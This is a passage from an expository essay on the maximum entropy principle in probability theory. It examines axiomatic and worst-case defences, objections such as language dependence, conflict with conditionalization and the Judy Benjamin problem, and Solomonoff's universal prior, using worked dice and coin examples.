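For the die, the counterpart of Machine A's uniform prior spreads credence evenly over all possible sets of chances for the six faces. If a reasoner with this prior learns that the die's long-run average is 5, its probability for each face i from one to five becomes 0.2/(6 − i). That gives 0.040, 0.050, 0.067, 0.100 and 0.200, and leaves 0.543 for six. This reasoner has the same constraint as the counting argument, but it started out indifferent between sets of chances rather than between sequences. The counting argument therefore shows what follows from indifference between sequences, but it doesn't show that a reasoner ought to have that kind of indifference.

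Jaynes adds that the predicted frequencies are overwhelmingly likely only if the analysis includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment. Two people with different information will predict different frequencies, and at most one can be right. Jaynes regards failed predictions as useful because they indicate a missing constraint. His main example is the work of the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who in effect maximized entropy subject to a known average energy. By 1900 it was clear that this method, applied to classical mechanics, gave wrong values for heat capacities and other properties. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the first ideas of quantum theory.

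The history is impressive, but the condition also protects the principle from refutation, since one can always blame a failure on an unknown constraint. Jaynes replies that this is true of any probability calculation. If a coin's results don't match a model of independent tosses with a fixed chance, we conclude that the model left something out rather than give up probability theory. The reply is fair, but it makes the maximum entropy distribution a hypothesis to test against further data, which is a more modest role than being the one correct state of belief.

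### Axioms for a rule of inference

John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different approach in 1980. They asked what conditions any sensible rule for turning constraints into probabilities should satisfy, and argued that only maximizing entropy (or minimizing relative entropy, if there is a prior) satisfies them all. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, list the conditions as follows:

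- *Uniqueness.* The same information always leads to a single distribution.
- *Permutation invariance.* Relabelling the outcomes does not change the result, apart from the labels.
- *Subset independence.* When a reasoner has information about separate groups of outcomes, it may apply the rule within each group or to the whole distribution, and the results agree.
- *System independence.* When a reasoner has separate information about separate systems, it may treat them one at a time or together, and the results agree.
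- *Maximality.* With no information, every outcome gets the same probability.

In 1990 Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská reached a similar conclusion in a setting closer to logic, where the information consists of linear constraints on the probabilities of sentences. Their conditions include ignoring irrelevant information and keeping one's probabilities the same after learning a constraint that those probabilities already satisfy.

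These results appeal to objective Bayesians because they seem to derive the maximum entropy principle from consistency, much as Cox derived the rules of probability. But a subjectivist can reject Shore and Johnson's first condition, that the answer must be unique, because it assumes the objectivist's side of the dispute. Their theorem therefore shows which answer to choose only if we already want a unique one.

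Jos Uffink raised a different objection in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), arguing that the proof uses a stronger assumption than the stated condition of system independence. In one example, a reasoner knows that two copies of the device each have a 0.75 probability of success but has no information about how they are related. Maximizing Shannon's entropy over the four joint outcomes makes the devices independent. The reasoner could instead minimize the sum of the squared probabilities, which is equivalent to maximizing one of Alfréd Rényi's entropies, another well-known measure of uncertainty.

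| Rule | Both succeed | Only the first | Only the second | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize Shannon's entropy | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Minimize the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both rules give each device a success probability of 0.75, so treating the devices together agrees with treating them separately. Excluding the second rule requires the joint distribution to be the product of the separate ones. Ferro and colleagues call this strong system independence and say that Shore and Johnson's formal proof relies on it. The weaker condition alone leaves a family of entropies with a continuous parameter, which includes Shannon's.

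The second row looks bad because the reasoner has become certain, without any evidence, that the devices will never fail together. Most people would prefer the first row, but consistency alone does not require that preference. It is a judgment about what to believe when one has no information about a relationship, which is different from having information that there is no correlation. Ferro and colleagues recommend the other entropies for some strongly correlated systems in ecology and economics, where the number of possible states does not grow exponentially with the system's size. Some physicists have replied that a properly stated consistency axiom does single out Shannon's entropy. Even if they are right, the axioms apply only to a reasoner whose information already has the form of constraints and who wants one distribution to represent it.

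### Protection against the worst case

The third defence treats the choice of distribution as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities q, an outcome x occurs, and the forecaster's penalty is the log loss −log q(x). The forecaster knows only that the true distribution satisfies certain constraints, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss over the distributions that satisfy them. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that the best choice is the maximum entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004) gives a short proof and extends the result to other loss functions.

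For the die, the maximum entropy forecast has a loss of 5.61 bits if a one comes up, 4.70 for a two, 3.79 for a three, 2.88 for a four, 1.97 for a five and 1.06 for a six. The loss falls by 0.91 bits with each step up because the forecast probabilities increase by a constant factor. The expected loss therefore depends only on the expected roll. For every die with an expected roll of 5, it is 1.97 bits, which is also the entropy of the forecast.

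The table compares this forecast with three others for some dice that satisfy the constraint. The last column gives the largest expected loss over all such dice.

| Forecast | Die always shows five | Four or six, equally likely | One with probability 0.2, six with 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Even credence over sets of chances, given the average | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.63 | 2.32 |
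| Fair with probability 0.4, otherwise always six | 3.91 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.91 |
| Four, five and six equally likely | 1.58 | 1.58 | infinite | infinite |

Each of the other forecasts does better on some dice and worse on others. No forecast can have a worst case below 1.97 bits, because when the true distribution is the maximum entropy one, the lowest possible expected loss is 1.97 bits, achieved by forecasting that distribution. Any other forecast loses more on average on that die, so its worst case is also higher.

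This is probably the clearest of the three arguments, because it shows what the reasoner gains. It also applies to data compression, where −log₂ q(x) is essentially the length of the code for x, so the maximum entropy distribution gives the code with the shortest guaranteed average length. But the guarantee matters only to a reasoner who cares about the worst case. One who thinks that dice which always show five are much rarer than dice that favour six may prefer the second forecast in the table. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximize entropy, and they warn that all such worst-case approaches have problems.

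The argument also depends on how the reasoner measures loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own version of entropy, and that under fairly general conditions maximizing that version protects against the worst case for that loss. For the squared penalty in the accuracy argument for coherence, the corresponding entropy is 1 − Σ pᵢ². Maximizing it for the die with an expected roll of 5 gives probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A forecaster who faces the squared penalty should thus give ones and twos zero probability, but under log loss this would risk an infinite penalty. The reasoner has the same information in both cases, so on this argument the information alone does not determine the prior. For continuous quantities, log loss also depends on the base measure, because q(x) is then a density relative to it.

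Finally, the constraint has to be true. If the die's expected roll is 4, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected loss of 2.88 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a forecaster who ignores the constraint and gives every face a probability of 1/6. Using the constraint is better than ignoring it only if the true expected roll is above about 4.33.

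## What are the objections to maximum entropy?

Critics raise five main objections to the maximum entropy principle. The probabilities it assigns depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. It can leave the reasoner unable to learn from experience. It seems to conflict with conditionalization. It needs expected values as inputs, though reasoners rarely know any. It also sometimes changes a credence to which the new information does not seem relevant. Each objection has a reply, but most replies add an assumption that the principle does not supply.

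### The choice of language

Suppose a machine must judge the colour of a ball it has not seen. If its language has only the descriptions "red" and "not red", maximum entropy gives red a probability of 1/2. If its language has "red", "blue" and "green", red gets 1/3, even though the machine has no more evidence about the ball. This is the same kind of problem as the cube factory, but with a finite list of outcomes.

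The best reply is that a list of outcomes contains information. A machine that knows the bag holds only red, blue and green balls knows more than a machine that has merely heard of red, so the two need not agree. *Invariant Equivocation* takes this view, tracing the number of possibilities to the reasoner's evidence and not to its whims. It also cites work by Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller for the claim that some dependence on representation is virtually unavoidable. The reply works when there is a known reason for the entries on the list. But a builder can split "not red" into two colours or two hundred without learning anything about the bag, and the machine's credence in red then reflects the builder's vocabulary. (Priors based on simplicity depend in a similar way on a choice of programming language.)

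Some changes of vocabulary are harmless. If the builder adds an unrelated proposition, such as "it is raining", every old possibility splits into two, and maximum entropy gives all the old statements the same probabilities as before. This property is called language invariance.

*Invariant Equivocation*, by Jürgen Landes and George Masterton, examines another change, which lets the reasoner express hypotheses about chances. Suppose the evidence shows only that the device's chance of success is at least 0.7. Under Williamson's rule, the reasoner adopts the credence with the highest entropy that fits the evidence, which is 0.7. If the reasoner can also express hypotheses about the chance, it can maximize entropy over those instead. It then spreads its credence evenly from 0.7 to 1, and its credence in success is the average, 0.85. The same evidence can therefore lead to different forecasts,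 depending on whether the reasoner's language includes chances.

Landes and Masterton favour a rule that takes the average of the probability functions the evidence allows, which they call the centre of mass. They prove that this rule is chance invariant, meaning that adding further levels, such as probabilities for hypotheses about chances, does not change the result. But it is not language invariant. If the builder adds "it is raining" to the machine's language, the average runs over distributions on four combinations of weather and success, and the credence in success falls from 0.85 to 0.81. Under maximum entropy, it stays at 0.70. Landes and Masterton count one invariance in favour of each rule and advise using whichever rule suits the circumstances. They expect that to be the centre of mass in most cases.

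They also argue that maximum entropy is a strange way to estimate a chance. When the uniform distribution does not fit the evidence, the principle normally gives a distribution at the edge of what the evidence allows, as with 0.7 above. In an example close to theirs, a coin comes from one of three mints. The first makes coins whose chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52, the second between 0.54 and 0.72, and the third between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, just as it would if the second and third mints did not exist, while the centre of mass gives about two-thirds.

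Suppose there are fifty mints of the third kind and one of each other kind. Both rules give the same answers as before, although the coin almost certainly favours heads by a wide margin. Landes and Masterton therefore add a step in which the reasoner first gives each of the 52 mints equal probability, and then averages within each mint's range. The credence in heads becomes 0.75. This answer is clearly better, but it depends on how the reasoner divides the situation into scenarios. They reply that the evidence determines the division. This is true when the scenarios are mints that one can count, but it is less clear in most other cases.

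For continuous quantities, the base measure has the same role as the language, and people can overlook it in real arguments. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote about when artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would arrive, a character named Humbali accuses him of overconfidence and appeals to maximum entropy to argue for a wider forecast. One respondent objected that Humbali was assuming by default that equal numbers of years are equally probable, without defending that choice. If the arrival is between 1 and 100 years away, a base measure uniform over years gives the first ten years a probability of 9 percent, while one uniform over the logarithm of the waiting time gives them 50 percent. If there is no upper limit, the uniform measure gives no answer, because a forecaster can always increase the entropy by spreading the probability more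 thinly.

Humbali falls back on the claim that a forecast spread over the next century, with a median of 30 years, is about as uncertain as anyone could realistically be, but this only makes his own prior the standard of uncertainty. Reversing the order of the years would change a forecasting problem, so the symmetry that justifies equal probabilities for the cards in a shuffled deck doesn't justify a uniform measure over years.

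### A thousand heads in a row

There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin tosses. Without constraints, maximum entropy gives each of them a probability of 1/2ⁿ. After 1,000 heads, the probability of another head is therefore

(1/2¹⁰⁰¹) / (1/2¹⁰⁰⁰) = 1/2.

Machine C uses this uniform prior over sequences. Constraining the expected number of heads does not help, because the tosses remain independent. Jaynes knew of the problem. A contributor to *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* contrasts the "poorly informed robot" in Jaynes's textbook with a reasoner who uses Laplace's rule and whose forecasts move close to the observed frequency.

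The uniform prior over sequences of tosses implies a strong prediction about the total number of heads, even though it appears to express ignorance. It assigns a 99.8 percent probability to getting between 45 and 55 percent heads in the first 1,000 tosses. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, describes the same effect with 100 unknown quantities, each between 0 and 100. A uniform prior over all of them implies that their average is close to 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.9. Brewer suggests that people who choose the uniform prior often do not intend this.

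The standard reply is to apply the principle to the coin's chance of heads, or to use a hierarchical model. A hierarchical model combines a prior over a hyperparameter, such as the coin's chance of heads, with a distribution for the tosses given that hyperparameter. Averaging over the hyperparameter makes the tosses informative about one another. But this seems to abandon maximum entropy, because a mixture of maximum entropy distributions does not generally maximize entropy under the original type of constraint.

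Brewer shows that the mixture does maximize entropy under a different constraint. Suppose T is some summary of the unknown quantities x, such as the number of heads. Instead of fixing only the expected value of T, the reasoner fixes its whole distribution. This is still an ordinary constraint, because the probability that T equals 2 is the expected value of a function that is 1 when T equals 2 and 0 otherwise. The solution has the form

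p(x) ∝ π(x) g(T(x)),

where π is the starting distribution and the function g is whatever gives T the required distribution. A hierarchical model whose second stage comes from a constraint on the expected value of T always has this form, so it is a maximum entropy distribution too.

For example, suppose the device runs three times, T is the number of successes, and the reasoner requires 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes to be equally probable. Each value of T then has probability 1/4, which maximum entropy divides evenly among the records with that number of successes.

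| Record of three runs | No constraint | Each number of successes equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Each record with two successes | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Each record with one success | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Three failures | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two successes, the probability of a third is 1/2 under the first prior and (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4 under the second. The second prior is machine A's, and its forecasts follow Laplace's rule. With a similar constraint on a longer sequence, the probability of another success after 1,000 in a row is 1001/1002.

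So the principle is compatible with learning, but nobody measured the constraint in the last column. The reasoner had to decide that every number of successes was equally probable, which amounts to choosing a uniform prior over the success rate. Jeffreys's prior would have led to a different constraint. Brewer chooses the prior for the hyperparameter so that the implied uncertainty about the summary looks appropriate. This is sensible, but the ability to learn then comes from a judgment about the summary, not from maximizing entropy.

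### Conflict with conditionalization

Suppose a reasoner gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6. It is about to learn the die's expected roll and will then adopt the maximum entropy distribution with that expected roll. Friedman and Shimony proved in 1971 that this policy agrees with conditionalization only if the reasoner is certain beforehand that the expected roll will be 3.5. Yu sets out the proof, which has four steps:

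1. For a reasoner who conditionalizes, the prior probability of a face is the average of its possible posterior probabilities, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. If m is the expected roll that the reasoner learns, then 1/6 = Σ P(m) × P(i | m) for every face i. (The sum becomes an integral if m can take any value from 1 to 6.)
2. If the posteriors are maximum entropy distributions, P(i | m) is e^(λi)/Z, where λ depends on m. As a function of i, this curves upwards unless λ is zero.
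3. A weighted average of functions that curve upwards also curves upwards, so it cannot equal 1/6 for all six faces.
4. The only way out is for all the weight to be on λ = 0, which means that m is 3.5.

The result is easier to see if we put the faces in pairs.

| Expected roll learned | One or six | Two or five | Three or four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.320 |
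| 2 or 5 | 0.499 | 0.293 | 0.208 |

Under maximum entropy, learning that a die's expected roll is anything other than 3.5 raises the probability of "one or six", and learning that it is 3.5 leaves the probability unchanged. A reasoner that expects such news should therefore already have a higher credence in "one or six". If it does not, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from it for 33.3 cents that pays a dollar on "one or six", then sell the ticket back after the announcement for 35.0 cents if the expected roll is 4, or 49.9 cents if it is 5. The bookmaker never loses, and breaks even only if the announced value is 3.5.

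Friedman and Shimony thought this result defeated Jaynes's aim of finding probabilities that reflect what a reasoner knows. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces has no grounds for certainty about its expected roll.

In 1985, Skyrms replied with the Bayesian version of the counting argument, in which the reasoner conditionalizes on the average of a long sequence of rolls. The reasoner can't conditionalize on "the expected roll is 5" using only the six outcomes of a single roll, because it isn't an event among them, but an average close to 5 is an event among sequences. Maximum entropy would then be a special case of conditionalization.

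Teddy Seidenfeld answered in 1986 that Friedman and Shimony's result also applies to Skyrms's construction. A uniform prior over sequences amounts to assuming that the die is fair, so by the law of large numbers the reasoner must be almost certain that the average will be close to 3.5. Under this prior, the probability of an average of 5 or more in 100 rolls is below one in 10¹⁹. Seidenfeld concluded that maximum entropy agrees with conditionalization only in a degenerate model and is not an extension of it.

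Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that the result is either harmless or a problem for every way of extending the set of possibilities. It could be harmless because, when there are infinitely many possibilities, an event can have probability zero without being impossible, so the reasoner can still learn that the expected roll is 5 and update. The physicist Arthur Hobson made a similar point in 1972. He thought the result looked absurd at first, but argued that even a prediction with probability one is only the best prediction from the available data, and experiment may prove it wrong.

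The second half of the dilemma starts from the fact that a reasoner who chooses any two of the prior over the faces, the rule for updating, and the prior over future evidence cannot freely choose the third. Asking for a uniform prior over the evidence does not help, because the reasoner would have to give up either equal probabilities for the faces or a stable rule for updating. The reasoner might also need different formulas for news about the expected roll and news about the variance. Yu argues that critics who reject every prior over evidence that they did not choose directly must also accept that conditionalization cannot handle information of this kind at all.

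Yu is right that every extension brings some prior over evidence, but some of these priors are worse than others. Yu's own alternative spreads credence evenly over all possible sets of chances for the six faces. This gives a probability of 1/120 to an expected roll of 5 or more, and about 1 percent to an average of at least 5 in 100 rolls. A reasoner can act on such a prior without offering absurd odds. Machine A also gives probability zero to each exact success rate, but this is a weak defense of Skyrms's prior, because machine A gives every range of rates some probability, while Skyrms's prior, in the limit, gives none to the whole range from 3.6 to 6. However, Yu's prior does not lead to the maximum entropy answer. After learning that the expected roll is 5, it gives a six a probability of 0.543 instead of 0.478. Under the theorem, a reasoner therefore still has to choose between keeping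 an open mind about the evidence and reaching the maximum entropy distribution after learning it.

Another response, given in Caticha's *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), is to treat minimizing relative entropy as the general method of updating, with Bayes's rule and Jaynes's maximum entropy principle as special cases. On this view, a constraint need not be an event that already has a prior probability, so step 1 of the proof does not apply. Foley and Scharfenaker instead treat Bayes's theorem as fundamental. Caticha's approach removes the contradiction between the rules, but a reasoner who can foresee what kind of constraint it will learn is still vulnerable to the bookmaker's trade.

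### Treating an observed average as an expectation

The reasoner in these examples learns the die's expected roll, but scientists usually have to substitute an observed average for it. Uffink argues that Jaynes does not justify this rule satisfactorily, and shows that the dispute over conditionalization depends crucially on which rule is used.

One fault of the usual rule is that it ignores the amount of data. If two rolls of a die come up four and six, their average is 5, and the rule gives a six a probability of 0.478. It would give the same probability after a million rolls with that average. After a single roll of six, the expected roll must be 6, so the reasoner becomes certain that the die always lands on six. A reasoner that starts with even credence over all sets of chances would instead raise its probability for a six on the next roll from 1/6 to 2/7. Its expectation approaches the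 observed average only as the data accumulate.

The reasoner also has to decide which statistics to use as constraints. A contributor to the online discussion *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* imagines 100 rolls of a die, of which 40 come up one or two. An analyst who uses only that count gives ones and twos a probability of 0.20 each and every other face 0.15. If the same rolls average 3.5, an analyst who uses only the average gives every face 1/6, and one who uses both facts gives a six a probability of 0.207. The contributor concludes that the method only moves the subjectivity of choosing a prior into the choice of statistics.

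Defenders in the same discussion reply that the principle applies to whatever one knows, so an analyst who knows both facts should use both. This resolves the disagreement among the three analysts but creates another problem. An analyst can calculate thousands of statistics from a few hundred rolls, and a distribution that matches all of them will reproduce the accidents of the sample. The defenders answer that a sample average is not the true expectation, and that an analyst who treats it as one assumes something she does not know. They are right, but their answer concedes Uffink's point, because the usual rule treats the sample average as the true expectation.

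Physics is a better source of constraints. In thermodynamics, physicists have theoretical grounds for treating average energy as the quantity that matters, and they can measure it very precisely in systems with enormous numbers of particles. The success of maximum entropy there does not automatically carry over to dice. Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, finds that the mathematics of the two problems is closely analogous, but that the dice lack physical properties crucial to statistical mechanics.

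For ordinary data, the most promising remedy is to treat the constraint as uncertain. Brewer notes that it would be unusual to know an expected value, since it is a property of a probability distribution and not of the things one observes. Foley and Scharfenaker let constraints hold approximately, within some tolerance. An analyst who does not know the right value or tolerance needs a prior over both, which she updates on the data by Bayes's theorem. A single six then no longer leads to certainty. But maximum entropy under the original constraint cannot provide this new prior, so she needs another source for it.

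### Judy Benjamin's radio message

In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981), Van Fraassen, who also devised the cube factory, tested the rule of minimizing relative entropy with a scene based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during a war game. Half of the region belongs to her own Blue Army and half to the Red Army. Each half is divided into a headquarters area and a second company area, and Judy assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. An officer then radios that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

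The message seems to say nothing about whether she is in Red territory, so her credence in that should apparently stay at 1/2. Minimizing relative entropy lowers it to 0.467. To see why, let r be her new credence in being in Red territory. The relative entropy of her new distribution to her old one, in bits, is

D = r log₂(2r) + (1 − r) log₂(2(1 − r)) + 0.189r.

The first two terms measure how far r has moved from 1/2. The last term is r times 0.189 bits, which measures the change within Red territory from even odds to three to one. Near r = 1/2 the first two terms are almost flat, so lowering r slightly increases them by less than it reduces the last term. The sum is smallest when r/(1 − r) = 2^(−0.189) = 0.877, which gives r = 0.467.

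If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, Judy's credence in Red would have fallen to 0.42, and it would approach 1/3 as his figure approached 1. Van Fraassen jokes that she seems to be indulging in wishful thinking, since she becomes more confident of being safe as the danger in Red territory grows. A figure of 1/4 would have the same effect as 3/4, because it changes the odds within Red territory by as much. Every figure except 1/2 therefore lowers her credence in Red, and if she knows such a message is coming, she is in the same position as the reasoner waiting to hear the die's expected roll.

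The philosopher P. M. Williams replied with a limiting case, which Van Fraassen reports in a footnote. If the officer's figure is 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red second company area. Conditionalizing on that eliminates one of four equally probable areas and leaves Red with a probability of 1/3. If her credence in Red varies smoothly with the officer's figure, some figures below 1 must lower it too. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification. It is a good argument if the officer's message amounts to ruling out one area. But if he has just learned that any patrol that enters Red territory gets taken to Red headquarters, his figure would again be 1, and Judy would have no reason to think she was less likely to have entered it.

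Anubav Vasudevan's 2020 defence uses the same kind of extension as Skyrms's. Yu reports that it handles information about the ratio of two outcomes and effectively agrees with maximum entropy. For example, if there are 100 patrols, each equally likely to be in any of the four areas, then before the message there are as many possible arrangements with 48 patrols in Red territory as with 52. Among the arrangements in which exactly three-quarters of the patrols in Red territory are in the headquarters area, about 1.8 times as many have 48 patrols in Red territory as have 52, because the condition restricts only the patrols there. As the number of patrols grows, the typical proportion in Red territory approaches 0.467.

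If Judy's patrol is one of many and the officer is reporting a frequency among them, 0.467 is right, given a uniform prior over arrangements. If he is describing the terrain or what the Red Army does with intruders, the number of arrangements is irrelevant and 1/2 is more reasonable. Both cases give the same constraint, "3/4 within Red", so a rule that uses only the constraint can't distinguish them.

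Other writers look for a different rule. In slides on the problem, Douven and Romeijn (2009) worry that all the distance-minimizing rules discussed for it change Judy's credence in Red, and that each changes it by a different amount, with no principled reason to prefer one. In a later article, *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), they argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem. Under this rule, the reasoner sets new probabilities for a group of exclusive possibilities and leaves everything conditional on them unchanged. Judy can set Red headquarters to 3/8, the Red second company area to 1/8 and Blue territory to 1/2. Douven and Romeijn also find a distance function that supports this choice. One such function is relative entropy with the old and new distributions exchanged, which is smallest when r is exactly 1/2.

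*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that intuition about Judy's case supports maximum entropy after all and that opponents misapply independence assumptions. Other philosophers, including Eva, Hartmann and Rad, have tried to justify the same answer. *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* (McCutcheon, 2019) criticized a draft of their work for problems they have since addressed. The dispute continues partly because both sides appeal to intuitions about a message whose origin is unclear in the story.

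### Williamson's version: starting again from all the evidence

Williamson's theory avoids the conflict with conditionalization because it does not update credences by conditionalizing. *Invariant Equivocation* explains that the theory has no priors or posteriors, only a body of evidence at each moment, which consists of whatever the reasoner rationally takes for granted. The reasoner works out which probability functions fit the evidence and adopts the one with the highest entropy. When the evidence changes, it repeats the calculation, and the theory does not require any particular relationship between new and old credences.

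To fit the evidence, credences must match what the reasoner knows about chances. If the evidence limits the chances to a certain set, the reasoner may adopt any member of the set or any average of its members. Averages are necessary when the outcome is already settled. If a coin has landed but nobody has looked, the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1. Averaging the two allows the reasoner to have a credence of 1/2, when it would otherwise have to be certain of heads or certain of tails.

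This answers Friedman and Shimony's objection. A reasoner who learns that the expected roll is 5 calculates the maximum entropy distribution from that fact, without using its earlier credences about what it would learn. The theory also avoids the problem of old evidence, the difficulty of explaining how a fact can support a hypothesis when the reasoner was certain of the fact before it thought of the hypothesis.

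Williamson's reasoner can also learn from a thousand heads, but only through what they establish about the coin's chance. The device succeeded in 300 of its 400 runs, so a conventional 95 percent confidence interval puts its success rate between 0.71 and 0.79. If the machine accepts that range, the credence with the highest entropy is 0.71, compared with machine A's forecast of 0.749. With a 99 percent interval, the forecast would be 0.69. The machine therefore needs a separate statistical method to turn records into ranges of chances, and its forecast depends on how strict that method is. A subjectivist could fairly say that choosing a confidence level has taken the place of choosing a prior.

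Maximum entropy also fails to select a single credence for some bodies of evidence. Suppose a machine knows only that a coin is biased towards heads. Its credence in heads must be above 1/2, but entropy keeps rising as the credence approaches 1/2, so no permitted credence has the highest entropy. In such cases, Williamson lets the reasoner choose any credence with sufficiently high entropy and decide on pragmatic grounds what counts as sufficient. He accepts that this leaves some room for subjective preference.

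A reasoner that gives up conditionalization also loses the protection it provides against sure loss. The bookmaker's trade on "one or six" works against Williamson's reasoner too, if the reasoner accepts any bet at its current odds and both know that it is about to learn the expected roll and that the value will not be 3.5. A reasoner that anticipates this news could refuse to trade, but it would then be using something other than its current credences to decide which bets are fair.

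Maximum entropy also creates a practical problem for machines. Machine A needs to keep only the number of successes and failures from its past runs, because its current distribution contains everything it needs for the next update. Williamson's reasoner cannot always update from its current distribution alone. Two machines may both have a credence of 1/2 in heads, one because it knows the coin is fair and the other because it knows nothing about the coin. If both then learn that the coin came from a mint whose coins have at least a 0.7 chance of heads, the second should move to 0.7, while the first has contradictory evidence and must work out which part is wrong. To respond correctly, each machine has to keep a record of its evidence and recalculate its credences whenever the record changes.

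## Can simplicity supply a prior for every problem?

Indifference and maximum entropy both start from a list of possibilities that somebody has drawn up, such as the six faces of a die, four areas on a map or the success rates from 0 to 1. A general-purpose reasoning machine will face problems for which nobody has drawn up a list. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for such problems. It treats every program a computer can run as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more probability.

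The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is a leading defender of this universal prior. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) accepts that indifference, symmetry and maximum entropy can supply good priors for small, well-defined sets of hypotheses, but argues that they typically fail for large ones. For example, indifference cannot supply a prior over an infinite list of separate hypotheses. The probabilities must add up to one, but they add up to infinity if every hypothesis gets the same positive probability, and to zero if every hypothesis gets zero. A prior over such a list therefore has to favour some hypotheses over others. Machine learning often deals with sets this large, and Hutter proposes favouring the simple hypotheses.

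### Learning without a preference

Even when the list is finite, indifference can make learning impossible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. If the learner began with equal credence in every function, it therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. Machine C has the same problem, because its prior is uniform over sequences of successes and failures.

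Computer scientists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does only as well as chance on the cases it hasn't seen, so a method that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

Suppose a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged. But taking the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits these three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. Family size gives no reason to prefer the first function, because it belongs to the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second belongs to an equally large family, x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family looks contrived, but explaining why requires a preference that doesn't come from the data.

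Experience with earlier problems does not supply the prior either, because learning which functions tend to occur is itself a learning problem, and the same theorem applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. If the original population contains every function in equal numbers, creatures that survive three days have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a fourth with a new input. Natural selection improves on chance only if some functions are more common than others from the start.

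In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) reply that the theorems depend on an absurd assumption, that a random jumble of data is as likely as data with a pattern. If every raven so far has been black, nobody thinks the next is equally likely to be any colour. This fairly describes how people reason, and it explains why the theorems need not discourage anyone who builds a learner. But Rathmanner and Hutter are making an assumption about the world, and assuming that there is *some* pattern doesn't settle which patterns to expect first.

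### Building the universal prior

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Different problems can be put in this form. The device's record becomes such a sequence if we write 1 for success and 0 for failure. To classify objects, Rathmanner and Hutter write each object followed by its label, add a new object at the end and predict the next label.

The prior then takes four steps:

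1. Treat every program that prints a sequence of bits as a hypothesis about the data.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
3. Drop the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

No program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends. This rule also keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

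Suppose a very limited machine can run only four programs, and the device succeeds three times in a row.

| Program | Output | Weight | Credence after three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1/4 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1/8 | 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1/8 | 1/5 |

The first and last programs fit the data and have weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A fourth success therefore has probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 4/5, which happens to match machine A's forecast.

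The real prior uses a universal machine, which can run any program that any computer can run. The prior probability that the data begin with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (A longer program that only adds superfluous bits to a shorter one doesn't count separately.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

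If the device has a success rate of 0.75, its record may be too irregular for a short program to print. Programs that calculate probabilities are then more convenient than programs that print bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and the hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). Hutter notes that this version of the prior agrees with the first up to a constant factor. In both, every hypothesis that fits the data keeps some weight, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised, but simpler ones get more, in line with Occam's razor.

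### A hundred bits of loss

The main argument for the universal prior is the bound on log loss mentioned earlier, which has a short proof. Suppose a mixture gives the hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … the weights w₁, w₂, …, so that its probability for a record x is

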